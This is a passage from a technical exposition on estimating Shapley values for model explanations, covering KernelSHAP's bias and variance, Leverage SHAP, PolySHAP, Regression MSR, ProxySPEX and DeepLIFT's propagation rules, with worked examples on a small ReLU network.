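Both averages are unbiased, but the solution multiplies the inverse of one by the other, and the mean of such a product is not the product of the means. Covert and Lee proved that the estimate converges to the Shapley values, but could not prove that it is unbiased at a given n.

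They also proposed an unbiased variant that replaces Â, an estimate of the matrix A, with A itself. A depends only on how often two features appear together in a sampled coalition, so it can be computed without running the model. Its diagonal entries are always 1/2, and with three features the others are 1/6. With the exact A, the solution is linear in the sampled values, and its average is the Shapley value.

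This variant is much noisier. In the ReLU network, a single sampled coalition S gives feature i the estimate 1 + 3v(S)(z_i − s/3), so the estimates are (9, −3, −3) for {1} and (7, 7, −11) for {1, 2}. The six possible estimates average to the exact values, but the variances of the three features sum to 43.8, so n coalitions give a total squared error of 43.8/n, compared with about 5.7/n for the original KernelSHAP when n is large. On the four datasets Covert and Lee tried, the unbiased variant needed between 24 and 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same error, while the original's bias was negligible.

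The difference arises because the original method's errors in Â and b̂ largely cancel, for example when feature 1 happens to appear too often in the sample. For an additive model they cancel completely, so KernelSHAP is exact once the sampled coalitions determine a unique solution. The unbiased variant uses the exact A, so nothing cancels the error in its sampled estimate of b, and its results vary even when the model is additive.

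Mayer and Wüthrich showed that the estimator is not strictly unbiased, for a technical reason. At any sample size, there is some chance that the sampled coalitions do not determine all the coefficients. If we draw five pairs at random for the ReLU network, the chance that all five are the same pair is 1/81. That pair determines one feature's attribution but not how the other two split the rest. The estimate then has no single value, so its average is not well defined.

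One can discard such samples and draw again. With three features, the remaining estimates are exactly unbiased, because the correction that efficiency requires falls on each feature equally often. With four or more features, symmetry no longer guarantees unbiased estimates.

Mayer and Wüthrich also derived the distribution of KernelSHAP's error for large samples. Efficiency lets us drop the last feature and describe each coalition by the d − 1 numbers x_j = z_j − z_d. Then, for a value function that is not additive,

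$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\phi-\phi)\;\to\;\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;J^{-1}IJ^{-1}\bigr),\qquad J=E[xx^{\top}],\quad I=E[r(S)^2\,xx^{\top}]$$

The variance thus falls in proportion to 1/n, as Covert and Lee had conjectured from experiments. It depends on the squared residuals, which measure how far the model is from additive, and not on the size of the outputs. In the ReLU network, the three variances are 1.31/n, 1.06/n and 3.31/n. They sum to 5.7/n, compared with 7/T for permutation sampling with T runs.

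Pairing each coalition with its complement reduces the network's total to 1.3/T. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that using a pair never gives a larger asymptotic variance than using a single coalition. But a pair takes two runs, and in the three-feature majority vote the second run again adds no information, because {1} and {2, 3} both give the estimate φ₁ = 0.

Paired KernelSHAP, like paired orders, is exact if features interact only in pairs, though it needs d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. The two methods differ when a model combines simple and complicated parts. In the five-player game where one pair of orders gave the first player's exact value of −0.8153, paired KernelSHAP gave −0.8593 after 100 random draws. A marginal contribution is the difference between two runs of the model, so any part that does not involve the feature cancels out. A regression fits all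 the features together, so misfit from one part of the model affects the coefficients of features in other parts.

### Leverage SHAP

Sampling in proportion to the kernel is a heuristic that favours the largest terms of the sum, which belong to very small and very large coalitions. With 79 features, KernelSHAP takes 20.5% of its draws from the 158 coalitions that contain one feature or all but one. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces the kernel with sampling probabilities that statisticians already used for large regressions.

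A regression has one row of inputs per observation, and the leverage score of a row measures how much the fitted value there depends on the observation itself. A score of 1 means that no other row can stand in for this one, while a score near zero means that many others carry the same information. For a coalition S, the row is

$$a_S=\sqrt{w(s)}\,\Bigl(z-\frac sd\mathbf 1\Bigr),\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom ds s(d-s)}$$

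Here w is the Shapley kernel without its constant factor, and subtracting s/d builds in the efficiency constraint. If A now denotes the matrix of all these rows, the leverage score is

$$\ell_S=a_S^{\top}(A^{\top}A)^{+}a_S$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse wherever one exists.

A matrix with 2^d − 2 rows is too large to write down, but symmetry makes that unnecessary. AᵀA treats all features alike, so it multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by a constant, which turns out to be 1/d. The pseudoinverse multiplies such a vector by d. The squared length of z − s/d is s(d − s)/d, so

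$$\ell_S=d\cdot\frac{1}{\binom ds s(d-s)}\cdot\frac{s(d-s)}{d}=\frac{1}{\binom ds}$$

The kernel gives very small and very large coalitions a large weight, but their rows in the regression matrix are short. These effects cancel, leaving each coalition of size s with a leverage score of 1/C(d,s). There are C(d,s) such coalitions, so the scores for each size sum to 1. Leverage SHAP therefore draws a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then a random coalition of that size. With 79 features, only 2.6% of the draws are coalitions of 1 or 78 features. Permutation sampling runs the model on coalitions with the same frequencies, because a random order of the features also produces every size equally often. To keep the Shapley values as the target, Leverage SHAP multiplies each squared error by the kernel weight μ(S) divided by the probability of drawing S.

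With three features, every score is 1/3 and the method draws coalitions just as KernelSHAP does. Sampling without replacement refines the method further. Six draws without replacement always give the exact answer because they cover all six of the network's coalitions, which six draws with replacement have a 1.5% chance of doing.

Musco and Witter proved the following guarantee. Write L(φ) for the full regression error, the sum of w(s) times the squared residual over all coalitions. For any ε and any fixed δ, with a number of runs of order

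$$d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

the estimate satisfies L(φ̂) ≤ (1 + ε)L(φ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of runs grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

The guarantee concerns the regression error, but it also limits the error in the attributions. The true Shapley values minimise L, and AᵀA multiplies their difference from the estimate by 1/d, so L(φ̂) exceeds L(φ) by exactly ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/d. It follows that

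$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le \varepsilon\,d\,L(\phi)$$

In the ReLU network, L(φ) is 17/18, so ε = 0.1 limits the total squared error to 0.28. For an additive model, L(φ) is zero and the estimate is exact. For a model with strong interactions, L(φ) can be large, and the guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. The 1/δ in the bound's second term means that high confidence requires many samples. The bound shows how the method scales, but users cannot calculate a sample size from it because it contains unspecified constants. KernelSHAP had no guarantee of this kind when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, but later work has provided one.

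These regressions take the value function as given, so they work with any choice of replacement values. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), for example, excludes hybrids that break a database's rules, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older", and then estimates Shapley values for the new game with KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP.

### Adding interactions to the formula

Since the error depends on how badly an additive formula fits, a natural remedy is a richer formula. PolySHAP, from Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, adds a coefficient for each of a chosen set of interactions. The coefficient for a group T counts only when all the features in T are present. After the fit, PolySHAP splits each interaction equally among its members:

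$$\hat\phi_i=\hat c_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\hat c_T}{|T|}$$

Here ĉ_i is the coefficient of feature i alone and the sum runs over the interactions that include it.

The formula need not contain every interaction in the model. If we fit it to all the coalitions with the kernel weights, we get the exact Shapley values whichever interactions we include. The proof for KernelSHAP still applies because the richer formula also has a coefficient for each single feature. At the best fit, moving credit between two of these coefficients cannot reduce the error, so the residual must again have Shapley values of zero.

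A formula with terms only for single features and pairs cannot reproduce the ReLU network's three-way term of 2. The best fit has coefficients 11/3, 5/3 and −1/3 for the single features, 1 for features 1 and 2, −2 for features 1 and 3, and −1 for features 2 and 3. It is off by 1/3 for every coalition of one or two features. It still gives the exact Shapley value for feature 1, 11/3 + 1/2 − 1 = 19/6, and for the other two features.

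When the regression is fitted to a sample of coalitions, a better fit leaves smaller residuals and so less sampling error. But the sample must have more runs than the formula has coefficients. With 79 features, single features and pairs need 3,160 coefficients, and adding all groups of three brings the total to 82,239. The time to solve the regression also grows at least with the square of the number of coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore allow the formula to include only some interactions, such as half of the three-way ones, and find smaller gains for games with 60 or more features.

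They also found that pairwise terms are unnecessary if the sampled coalitions come in complementary pairs. Paired KernelSHAP then returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as PolySHAP with all pairwise interactions, provided that both regressions have a unique solution. To see why, suppose that features j and k have an interaction of size c. KernelSHAP uses a complementary pair only through the difference v(S) − v(N∖S), and the interaction contributes

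$$c\,z_jz_k-c\,(1-z_j)(1-z_k)=c\,(z_j+z_k-1)$$

The right-hand side contains no product, so in the difference the interaction looks like two separate effects of equal size, which an additive formula fits perfectly. This holds whatever other interactions the model has, extending Mayer and Wüthrich's result, which covered only models without higher interactions. KernelSHAP also needs far fewer runs to get this benefit, since it estimates only d coefficients. With paired sampling, PolySHAP therefore improves on KernelSHAP only when it includes interactions among at least three features.

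### Correcting the fitted formula: Regression MSR

Decision trees can also represent interactions, and they have fast exact Shapley values. However, if we simply replace v with a fitted tree model f, the result is f's Shapley values, and any misfit becomes an error. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, add a correction. By additivity,

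$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

Their method, Regression MSR, computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling. The abbreviation stands for maximum sample reuse, a way of sampling that uses the grouped form of Shapley's formula. Let c_i(S) be the weight of coalition S in that form, which is 1/(s C(d,s)) if i is in S and −1/((d − s) C(d,s)) if not. If the method draws m coalitions with probabilities D(S), the estimate is

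$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\bigl[v(S_j)-f(S_j)\bigr]\frac{c_i(S_j)}{D(S_j)}$$

For a fixed f, this is unbiased. Each coalition appears with probability D(S), which cancels the D(S) in the denominator, so the second term averages to the sum of [v(S) − f(S)]c_i(S) over all coalitions, or φ_i(v − f). The variance is at most

$$\frac1m\sum_S\bigl[v(S)-f(S)\bigr]^2\frac{c_i(S)^2}{D(S)}$$

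so it shrinks as f gets closer to v.

The unbiased variant of KernelSHAP sets f to zero, draws coalitions from the Shapley kernel, and counts the full coalition's term exactly. Because f is zero, the variance depends on the outputs themselves. In the ReLU network, the choice of f makes a large difference. The figures in the table are for m independent draws from the six coalitions, with f fixed in advance.

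| Function f | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Zero | 43.8/m |
| The network without its ReLU | 7.8/m |
| Best additive formula | 5.7/m |
| Best formula with pairs | 0.67/m |
| v itself | 0 |

Without the ReLU, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4. The networks with and without the ReLU differ by 3 on {3} and by 1 on {2, 3}, which gives corrections of −3 and −2 for feature 1. The other four coalitions give corrections of zero. The average over all six coalitions is −5/6, and adding it to 4 gives the correct value of 19/6.

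In practice, the runs used to train f and the runs used to correct it come from the same limited budget. If the method trains f on all m coalitions and then corrects it on those same coalitions, the estimate is no longer unbiased. A flexible tree model may match the sampled values almost perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere. The measured residuals are then too small, so the correction is too weak and the estimate stays close to φ_i(f).

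Cross-fitting avoids this. The method splits the coalitions into k parts. For each part, it trains a separate f on the other parts and corrects it on the part left out. It then averages the k results. Given its training data, each f is fixed before the method uses the held-out coalitions, so the argument for a fixed f applies. Each of the k estimates is therefore unbiased, and so is their average. Witter and colleagues use k = 10, which trains each f on 90% of the runs and still uses every run once for a correction.

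When coalitions are sampled without replacement, f has not been fitted to the held-out ones, so their residuals tend to be larger than the average over all coalitions. Treating them as typical would bring back a bias. The revised algorithm therefore includes the exact residuals for the training coalitions and uses the held-out residuals to represent only the coalitions outside the training set.

Linear MSR uses an additive f and Tree MSR uses XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors of the ones before. Here the trees take only zeros and ones as inputs, one for each feature's absence or presence. Their Shapley values have a simple form. Suppose a leaf has the value u and requires a particular features to be present and b others to be absent. In a random order, a required feature completes the conditions if it comes last among the a and before all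 of the b. The leaf's contributions are therefore

$$u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{and}\quad -u\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

for each feature that must be present and each that must be absent. Adding these over the leaves of all the trees gives φ_i(f).

Without cross-fitting, Linear MSR is identical to Leverage SHAP on the same sample, because its corrections are sums of the residuals weighted in proportion to μ(S)(z_i − s/d)/D(S), and the least-squares fit makes these sums zero. Cross-fitting removes the bias of Linear MSR but changes its accuracy little. For Tree MSR, cross-fitting usually reduces the error but requires training ten models instead of one. With very few runs, the trees fit the game poorly and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

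### ProxySPEX for inputs with hundreds of features

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also fits boosted trees, but to find the important interactions in inputs such as film reviews of 256 to 512 words, where each run of a language model takes a lot of compute. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs for 100 features. ProxySPEX matches SPEX's fit with about a tenth as many runs.

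The saving is possible because, in the models tested, when a group of features had a strong interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually had strong effects too. In sentiment classification and image captioning, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a leading interaction were also among the leading ones. Decision trees suit such functions because they grow one split at a time. A tree can split on one word that has an effect, then on a second word that matters when the first is present, and so on.

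ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets of the words, masking the rest, and trains the trees on the outputs. It then rewrites the trees as a sum of parity functions. The parity function of a group T is 1 when an even number of its features are present and −1 when an odd number are:

$$f(S)=\sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

The F(T) are the Fourier coefficients of f. ProxySPEX keeps the largest, and about 200 were enough to preserve the fit in the two tasks. It may then re-estimate them by regression on the same runs.

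The Shapley values follow from the axioms. Features outside T get nothing from T's parity function, and those inside get equal shares of the change between the empty and full coalitions. That change is −2 if T has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number, so

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

In the ReLU network, F({1}) is −1.5 and F({1, 2, 3}) is −0.25, which gives feature 1 a value of 3 + 1/6 = 19/6.

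This formula also explains why PolySHAP with paired sampling gives the same estimates with interactions up to order four as with interactions up to order three, which Fumagalli and colleagues observed but did not prove. The parity function of a group with an even number of features has the same value on a coalition and on its complement, so it drops out of their difference. Shapley values do not depend on these groups either, so adding interactions of an even order does not change the estimates.

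ProxySPEX does not correct for the misfit v − f, and it discards the smaller coefficients, so extra runs are not guaranteed to bring it to the exact Shapley values. Regression MSR reaches them once it has run every coalition. ProxySPEX's samples also match Shapley's formula poorly. With 256 words and all subsets equally likely, about 96% of the samples keep between 112 and 144 words, but those sizes carry only 13% of the formula's weight. The trees must extrapolate to the other sizes. According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five runs per feature, and less accurate with moderate or large budgets.

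## DeepLIFT's rules as Shapley values of a network's parts

Sampling even one random order of 79 features takes 80 runs of the model. DeepLIFT is faster because it uses the values inside a neural network. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the explicand, then works backwards from the output to the inputs in one pass, however many features there are. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) sets out the method's rules. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) shows that these rules compute exact Shapley values for small parts of the network and combine them as if the network were linear.

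### Differences from a baseline

The gradient of the output with respect to an input also takes one backward pass, but it describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a network computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1). Both gradients are zero because the output is flat around the explicand, even though the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. The same failure occurs with 1 OR 1, where hiding either input changes nothing. Gradients can also change abruptly. For ReLU(x − 10), the gradient times the input is 0 when x is just below 10 and about 10 when x is just above it, although the output barely changes.

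DeepLIFT replaces the tiny change with the whole difference between explicand and baseline. For any neuron t, let Δt be its value on the explicand minus its value on the baseline. The contribution C(Δx, Δt) is the part of Δt that the method assigns to Δx. The contributions of the neurons x₁, …, xₙ that determine t must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^n C(\Delta x_i,\Delta t)=\Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is efficiency, applied to every neuron as well as to the output. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference, like a slope over a finite step:

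$$m(\Delta x,\Delta t)=\frac{C(\Delta x,\Delta t)}{\Delta x}$$

Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as derivatives. Suppose the inputs x_i feed hidden neurons y_j, which feed the output z. If a_ij is the multiplier from x_i to y_j and b_j is the multiplier from y_j to z, then the multiplier from x_i to z is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,b_j$$

The backward pass computes these multipliers layer by layer. At the end, each feature's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

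DeepLIFT chooses the multipliers within each layer according to the type of function. In a linear layer, y = b + Σw_i x_i, the constant b cancels out of Δy and the multiplier of x_i is its weight w_i. For a nonlinear function with one input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

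The Rescale rule fixes both failures of the gradient. We can write min(1, x₁ + x₂) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Between baseline and explicand, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each feature gets 0.5, its exact Shapley value. For ReLU(x − 10) with x slightly above 10, x's attribution equals the small increase in the output.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation, except that the ratio Δy/Δx replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function. Programmers can therefore implement it by overriding a few derivatives in standard software. The ratio is the function's average slope between baseline and explicand, which is why Rescale agrees with Integrated Gradients at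 a single unit.

Users also have to choose which output to explain. Suppose the last step is a sigmoid, which turns the sum x₁ + x₂ into a probability, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. For the input (50, 0), DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 to x₁. For (100, 100), it assigns x₁ only 0.25, although x₁ has doubled, because the probability cannot rise above 1 and x₂ gets half of the increase. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sum instead of the probability. The exact Shapley values of x₁ for the probability would also be 0.5 and 0.25, so the drop comes from the choice of output, not from an error in DeepLIFT.

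### Early links to Shapley values

In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) pointed out that DeepLIFT's attributions are Shapley values of a linearised network, in which straight lines replace the nonlinear functions. They suggested using DeepLIFT as a fast approximation that needs no sampling. They also argued that Shapley values could be used to decide how to linearise each component, a choice that DeepLIFT's designers had made by intuition.

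In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee turned this into a method called Deep SHAP. It computes Shapley values for the inputs of each simple component, divides each value by that input's difference from its baseline to get a multiplier, and passes the multipliers back through the network with DeepLIFT's chain rule.

The change can help with the max function, which returns the largest of its inputs. Suppose three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns a dollar for each correct answer by its best member, or $5 in total. DeepLIFT used the gradient for such functions, which gives the first man all $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 if he joins before the first man, which happens in half of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. When Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, their answers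 agreed much better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT.

However, their brief account of the link did not derive DeepLIFT's own rules. Chen and colleagues derived them in 2019, starting with the case that involves no approximation.

### From linear networks to the Rescale rule

Without nonlinear functions, a network of any depth reduces to a single linear equation. A feature's exact Shapley value is then its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. The coefficient is the sum, over all paths from the feature to the output, of the product of the weights along the path. With one hidden layer, this gives

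$$\phi_i=\sum_j w^{(2)}_j\,w^{(1)}_{ij}\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

where w⁽¹⁾ and w⁽²⁾ are the weights into and out of the hidden units. Suppose h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ + 3h₂. The paths from x₁ add up to 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 and those from x₂ to 1·1 − 1·3 = −2, which matches y = 5x₁ − 2x₂.

The same calculation can stop at the hidden layer on the way. Let h_j and h′_j be a hidden unit's values on the explicand and the baseline. The unit's own Shapley value, and the part of it that passes to feature i, are

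$$\phi(h_j)=w^{(2)}_j(h_j-h'_j),\qquad \phi_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\phi(h_j)}{h_j-h'_j}\,w^{(1)}_{ij}(x_i-x'_i)$$

The fraction equals the weight w⁽²⁾_j, so adding the parts over j gives the path formula again.

Now let the network be a single nonlinear unit, y = g(h) with h = Σw_i x_i. Since g has only one input, efficiency alone determines that input's Shapley value. The Rescale rule computes it and then passes it back with the linear formula:

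$$\phi(h)=g(h)-g(h'),\qquad \hat\phi_i=\frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}\,w_i(x_i-x'_i)$$

In the running example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (4, 2, 3), both h and g(h) rise from 0 to 3, so Rescale's multiplier is 1 and its attributions are (4, 2, −3). The exact Shapley values are (19/6, 10/6, −11/6). Rescale's attributions are therefore too high by 5/6 for feature 1 and by 1/3 for feature 2, and too low by 7/6 for feature 3.

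The value of 3 for h and the features' contributions of 4, 2 and −3 to h are exact. The error arises when Rescale passes the 3 back in proportion to those contributions, which treats the ReLU as a straight line through its values at the baseline and the explicand. This gives the same result as removing the ReLU from the network, which would make the values of the coalitions {3} and {2, 3} negative instead of 0.

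Rescale is therefore exact if g is linear over all the values that h takes on the hybrid inputs. It is also exact if every feature contributes the same amount to h, as in the min(1, x₁ + x₂) example, because symmetry then requires equal shares. It is least accurate when large positive and negative contributions to h nearly cancel.

### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (5, 3), the ReLU's multiplier is 1. Rescale therefore gives x₁ a total of 0, from 5 through the direct connection and −5 through the ReLU, and gives x₂ all 3 units. But neither input alone raises the minimum above 0, so the exact Shapley values are 1.5 each.

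The RevealCancel rule deals separately with the inputs that raise h and those that lower it. Let h₊ be the part of the sum from features with w_i(x_i − x′_i) > 0 and h₋ the part from the rest, with h′₊ and h′₋ their values on the baseline. Chen and colleagues treat the two parts as players in a game and average over the two orders in which they can arrive:

$$\phi(h_+)=\tfrac12\bigl[g(h_++h_-)-g(h'_++h_-)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(h_++h'_-)-g(h'_++h'_-)\bigr]$$

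$$\phi(h_-)=\tfrac12\bigl[g(h_++h_-)-g(h_++h'_-)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(h'_++h_-)-g(h'_++h'_-)\bigr]$$

The 2019 paper prints the positive part's label on both lines, but the lower line is the negative part's share. Each share then passes back linearly within its own part:

$$\hat\phi_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\phi(h_+)}{h_+-h'_+}\,w_i(x_i-x'_i)&\text{if } w_i(x_i-x'_i)>0\\[2ex]\dfrac{\phi(h_-)}{h_--h'_-}\,w_i(x_i-x'_i)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

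In the running example, features 1 and 2 form the positive part, which rises from 0 to 6, and feature 3 forms the negative part, which falls from 0 to −3. The ReLU returns 6 for the positive part alone, 0 for the negative part alone and 3 for both. The positive part's share is therefore ½(3 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 4.5, and the negative part's is ½(3 − 6) + ½(0 − 0) = −1.5. The multipliers are 4.5/6 = 0.75 and −1.5/−3 = 0.5.

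| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.17 | 1.67 | −1.83 | 0 |
| Rescale | 4 | 2 | −3 | 2.17 |
| RevealCancel | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.17 |

Permutation sampling needs 21 orders to bring its expected squared error as low as RevealCancel's in this example.

RevealCancel's remaining error comes mostly from treating features 1 and 2 as one player. In the full game, feature 3 is equally likely to arrive first, second or last. It subtracts nothing if it comes first, 2.5 on average if it comes second and 3 if it comes last, for an average of 11/6. When features 1 and 2 can only arrive together, feature 3 is never second, and the average falls to 1.5, which is 1/3 too small. The positive part's share is also 1/3 too small. Splitting this share linearly between features 1 and 2 adds a smaller error. Even if the positive part had its correct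 total of 29/6, a 4 to 2 split would give feature 1 about 3.22 and feature 2 about 1.61, compared with exact values of 3.17 and 1.67.

For min(x₁, x₂), each part contains a single feature, so RevealCancel gives the exact 1.5 to both.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on images of handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel identified the pixels to erase better than the other backward methods and Integrated Gradients did. Using Rescale instead on some layers made the results worse.

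The results were different for simulated DNA, into which Shrikumar and colleagues inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. They trained a network to detect each pattern and the presence of both. For the output that required both, Rescale sometimes gave no positive credit to a strong TAL1 pattern. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer fixed this, but also using it on the convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for patterns, made the attributions noisier than keeping Rescale there.

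They suggest that when a pattern detector stays off, its inputs may be only noise and should get no credit. Rescale gives them none, because the unit's output has not changed. Exact Shapley values would often give them some credit. If a unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 0, but x₁ alone would have produced 2, so the Shapley values are 1 and −1. Rescale may thus have given the more useful explanation in the convolutional layers, even though it was further from the Shapley values.

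### Splitting the inputs into more groups

*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) treats DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules as cases of a k-partition approximation, which divides a unit's inputs into k groups, computes each group's exact Shapley value, and passes it back linearly to the group's members. Rescale uses one group, and RevealCancel uses two, split at a contribution of zero. Chen and colleagues also tried splitting at the mean contribution.

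More groups can reduce the error, but k groups have 2^k coalitions at every unit. Each coalition requires only one evaluation of the nonlinear function, not a run of the whole network, so using a few groups is practical. With one group per input, the result is exact for that unit.

The choice of groups matters as well as their number. These are all the ways to group the three inputs of the running example:

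| Groups | Attributions | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, as in Rescale | 4, 2, −3 | 2.17 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 4, 2, −3 | 2.17 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 3.5, 1, −1.5 | 0.67 |
| {1, 2} and {3}, as in RevealCancel | 3, 1.5, −1.5 | 0.17 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 3.17, 1.67, −1.83 | 0 |

Grouping features 1 and 3 together hides most of feature 3's effect, because their contributions of 4 and −3 add up to 1 and the group never turns the ReLU off. Grouping features by the sign of their contributions keeps such opposing features apart.

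Even exact values for every unit would not make the whole network's attributions exact. Consider

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-x_3\bigr)$$

with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (1, 1, 1). The inner unit turns on only if both x₁ and x₂ are present, so its exact Shapley values are 1/2 each. The outer unit subtracts x₃ from the inner unit's output, and its exact values are 1/2 for the inner unit and −1/2 for x₃. RevealCancel computes all of these correctly, and the chain rule combines them into (1/4, 1/4, −1/2).

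The exact values for the whole network are (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). In the outer unit's game, the inner unit is a single player, so it comes before x₃ in half of the orders. In the full game, the output turns on only if x₁ and x₂ both come before x₃, which happens in a third of the orders. This error comes entirely from joining the layers, so using more groups within each unit would not remove it.

### Why the attributions still add up

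The individual errors sum to zero, however large they are. Chen and colleagues prove this for any series of models in which the attributions at each stage satisfy efficiency. The stages can be network layers or, for example, a network followed by decision trees.

Suppose one stage has outputs u₁, …, uₙ, and its attribution method assigns c_lj of the change Δu_j to the stage's input x_l. Efficiency within the stage means that Σ_l c_lj = Δu_j. Write ψ(u_j) for the part of the final prediction that the later stages have already assigned to u_j. The generalised Rescale rule passes it back as

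$$\psi(x_l)=\sum_j c_{lj}\,\frac{\psi(u_j)}{\Delta u_j}$$

Adding over the inputs gives

$$\sum_l\psi(x_l)=\sum_j\frac{\psi(u_j)}{\Delta u_j}\sum_l c_{lj}=\sum_j\psi(u_j)$$

Each stage therefore passes back exactly the total it received. By efficiency, the total at the last stage is f(x) − f(x′), so by induction it is the same at every earlier stage and at the input features. With several baselines, the averaged attributions sum to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction.

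The formula is undefined when Δu_j = 0, so Chen and colleagues set the fraction to zero in that case. This leaves the total attribution unchanged as long as the later stages assign no credit to a unit whose value has not changed, but it can divide the credit incorrectly among the inputs, even in a linear network. In the earlier example with h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ + 3h₂, take a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1). Since h₂ is 0 for both, the convention drops every path through it and gives attributions of (2, 1). The exact values are (5, −2), which also add up to 3. DeepLIFT's linear rule avoids the problem because it uses the weight as the multiplier, with no division.

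### Large errors and equivalent networks

Attributions can satisfy efficiency and still be far from the Shapley values, and neither rule comes with a general bound on that error. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (1001, 1000), the output is 1. Rescale gives (1001, −1000), while the exact Shapley values are (501, −500). Raising both inputs by the same amount increases the error without limit and leaves the output unchanged.

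RevealCancel is exact in that case, but it reduces to Rescale when all contributions have the same sign. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 10) with inputs of 10 and 1, neither input alone turns the unit on, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Both rules give 10/11 to x₁ and 1/11 to x₂. DeepLIFT is deterministic, so repeating the calculation does not reveal such errors.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to DeepLIFT on different grounds. They require implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Exact Shapley values meet this condition because they depend only on outputs. Their counterexample for DeepLIFT is the pair

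$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside their outer ReLUs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks return 0.

Both networks return 1 for the explicand (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the outer ReLU's input in f rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2 and Rescale gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5). In g, the inner ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so Rescale gives (2, −1). The exact Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, which Rescale happens to match for f but not for g.

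RevealCancel gives the exact answer for both of these networks, but it is not implementation invariant either. If we rebuild the running example so that a separate linear unit first computes a = x₂ − x₃ and the ReLU then receives x₁ + a, the function stays the same. But RevealCancel now groups features 2 and 3, since a falls by 1, and the attributions change from (3, 1.5, −1.5) to (3.5, 1, −1.5).

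Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but generally not for finite differences. The rule holds for finite differences along a chain of units with one input each, because the intermediate differences cancel, so the failure requires units that combine several inputs. This matters in practice because training could produce either of two equivalent networks by chance, and a user would get a different explanation of the same behaviour depending on which one it produced.

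### Products and attention layers

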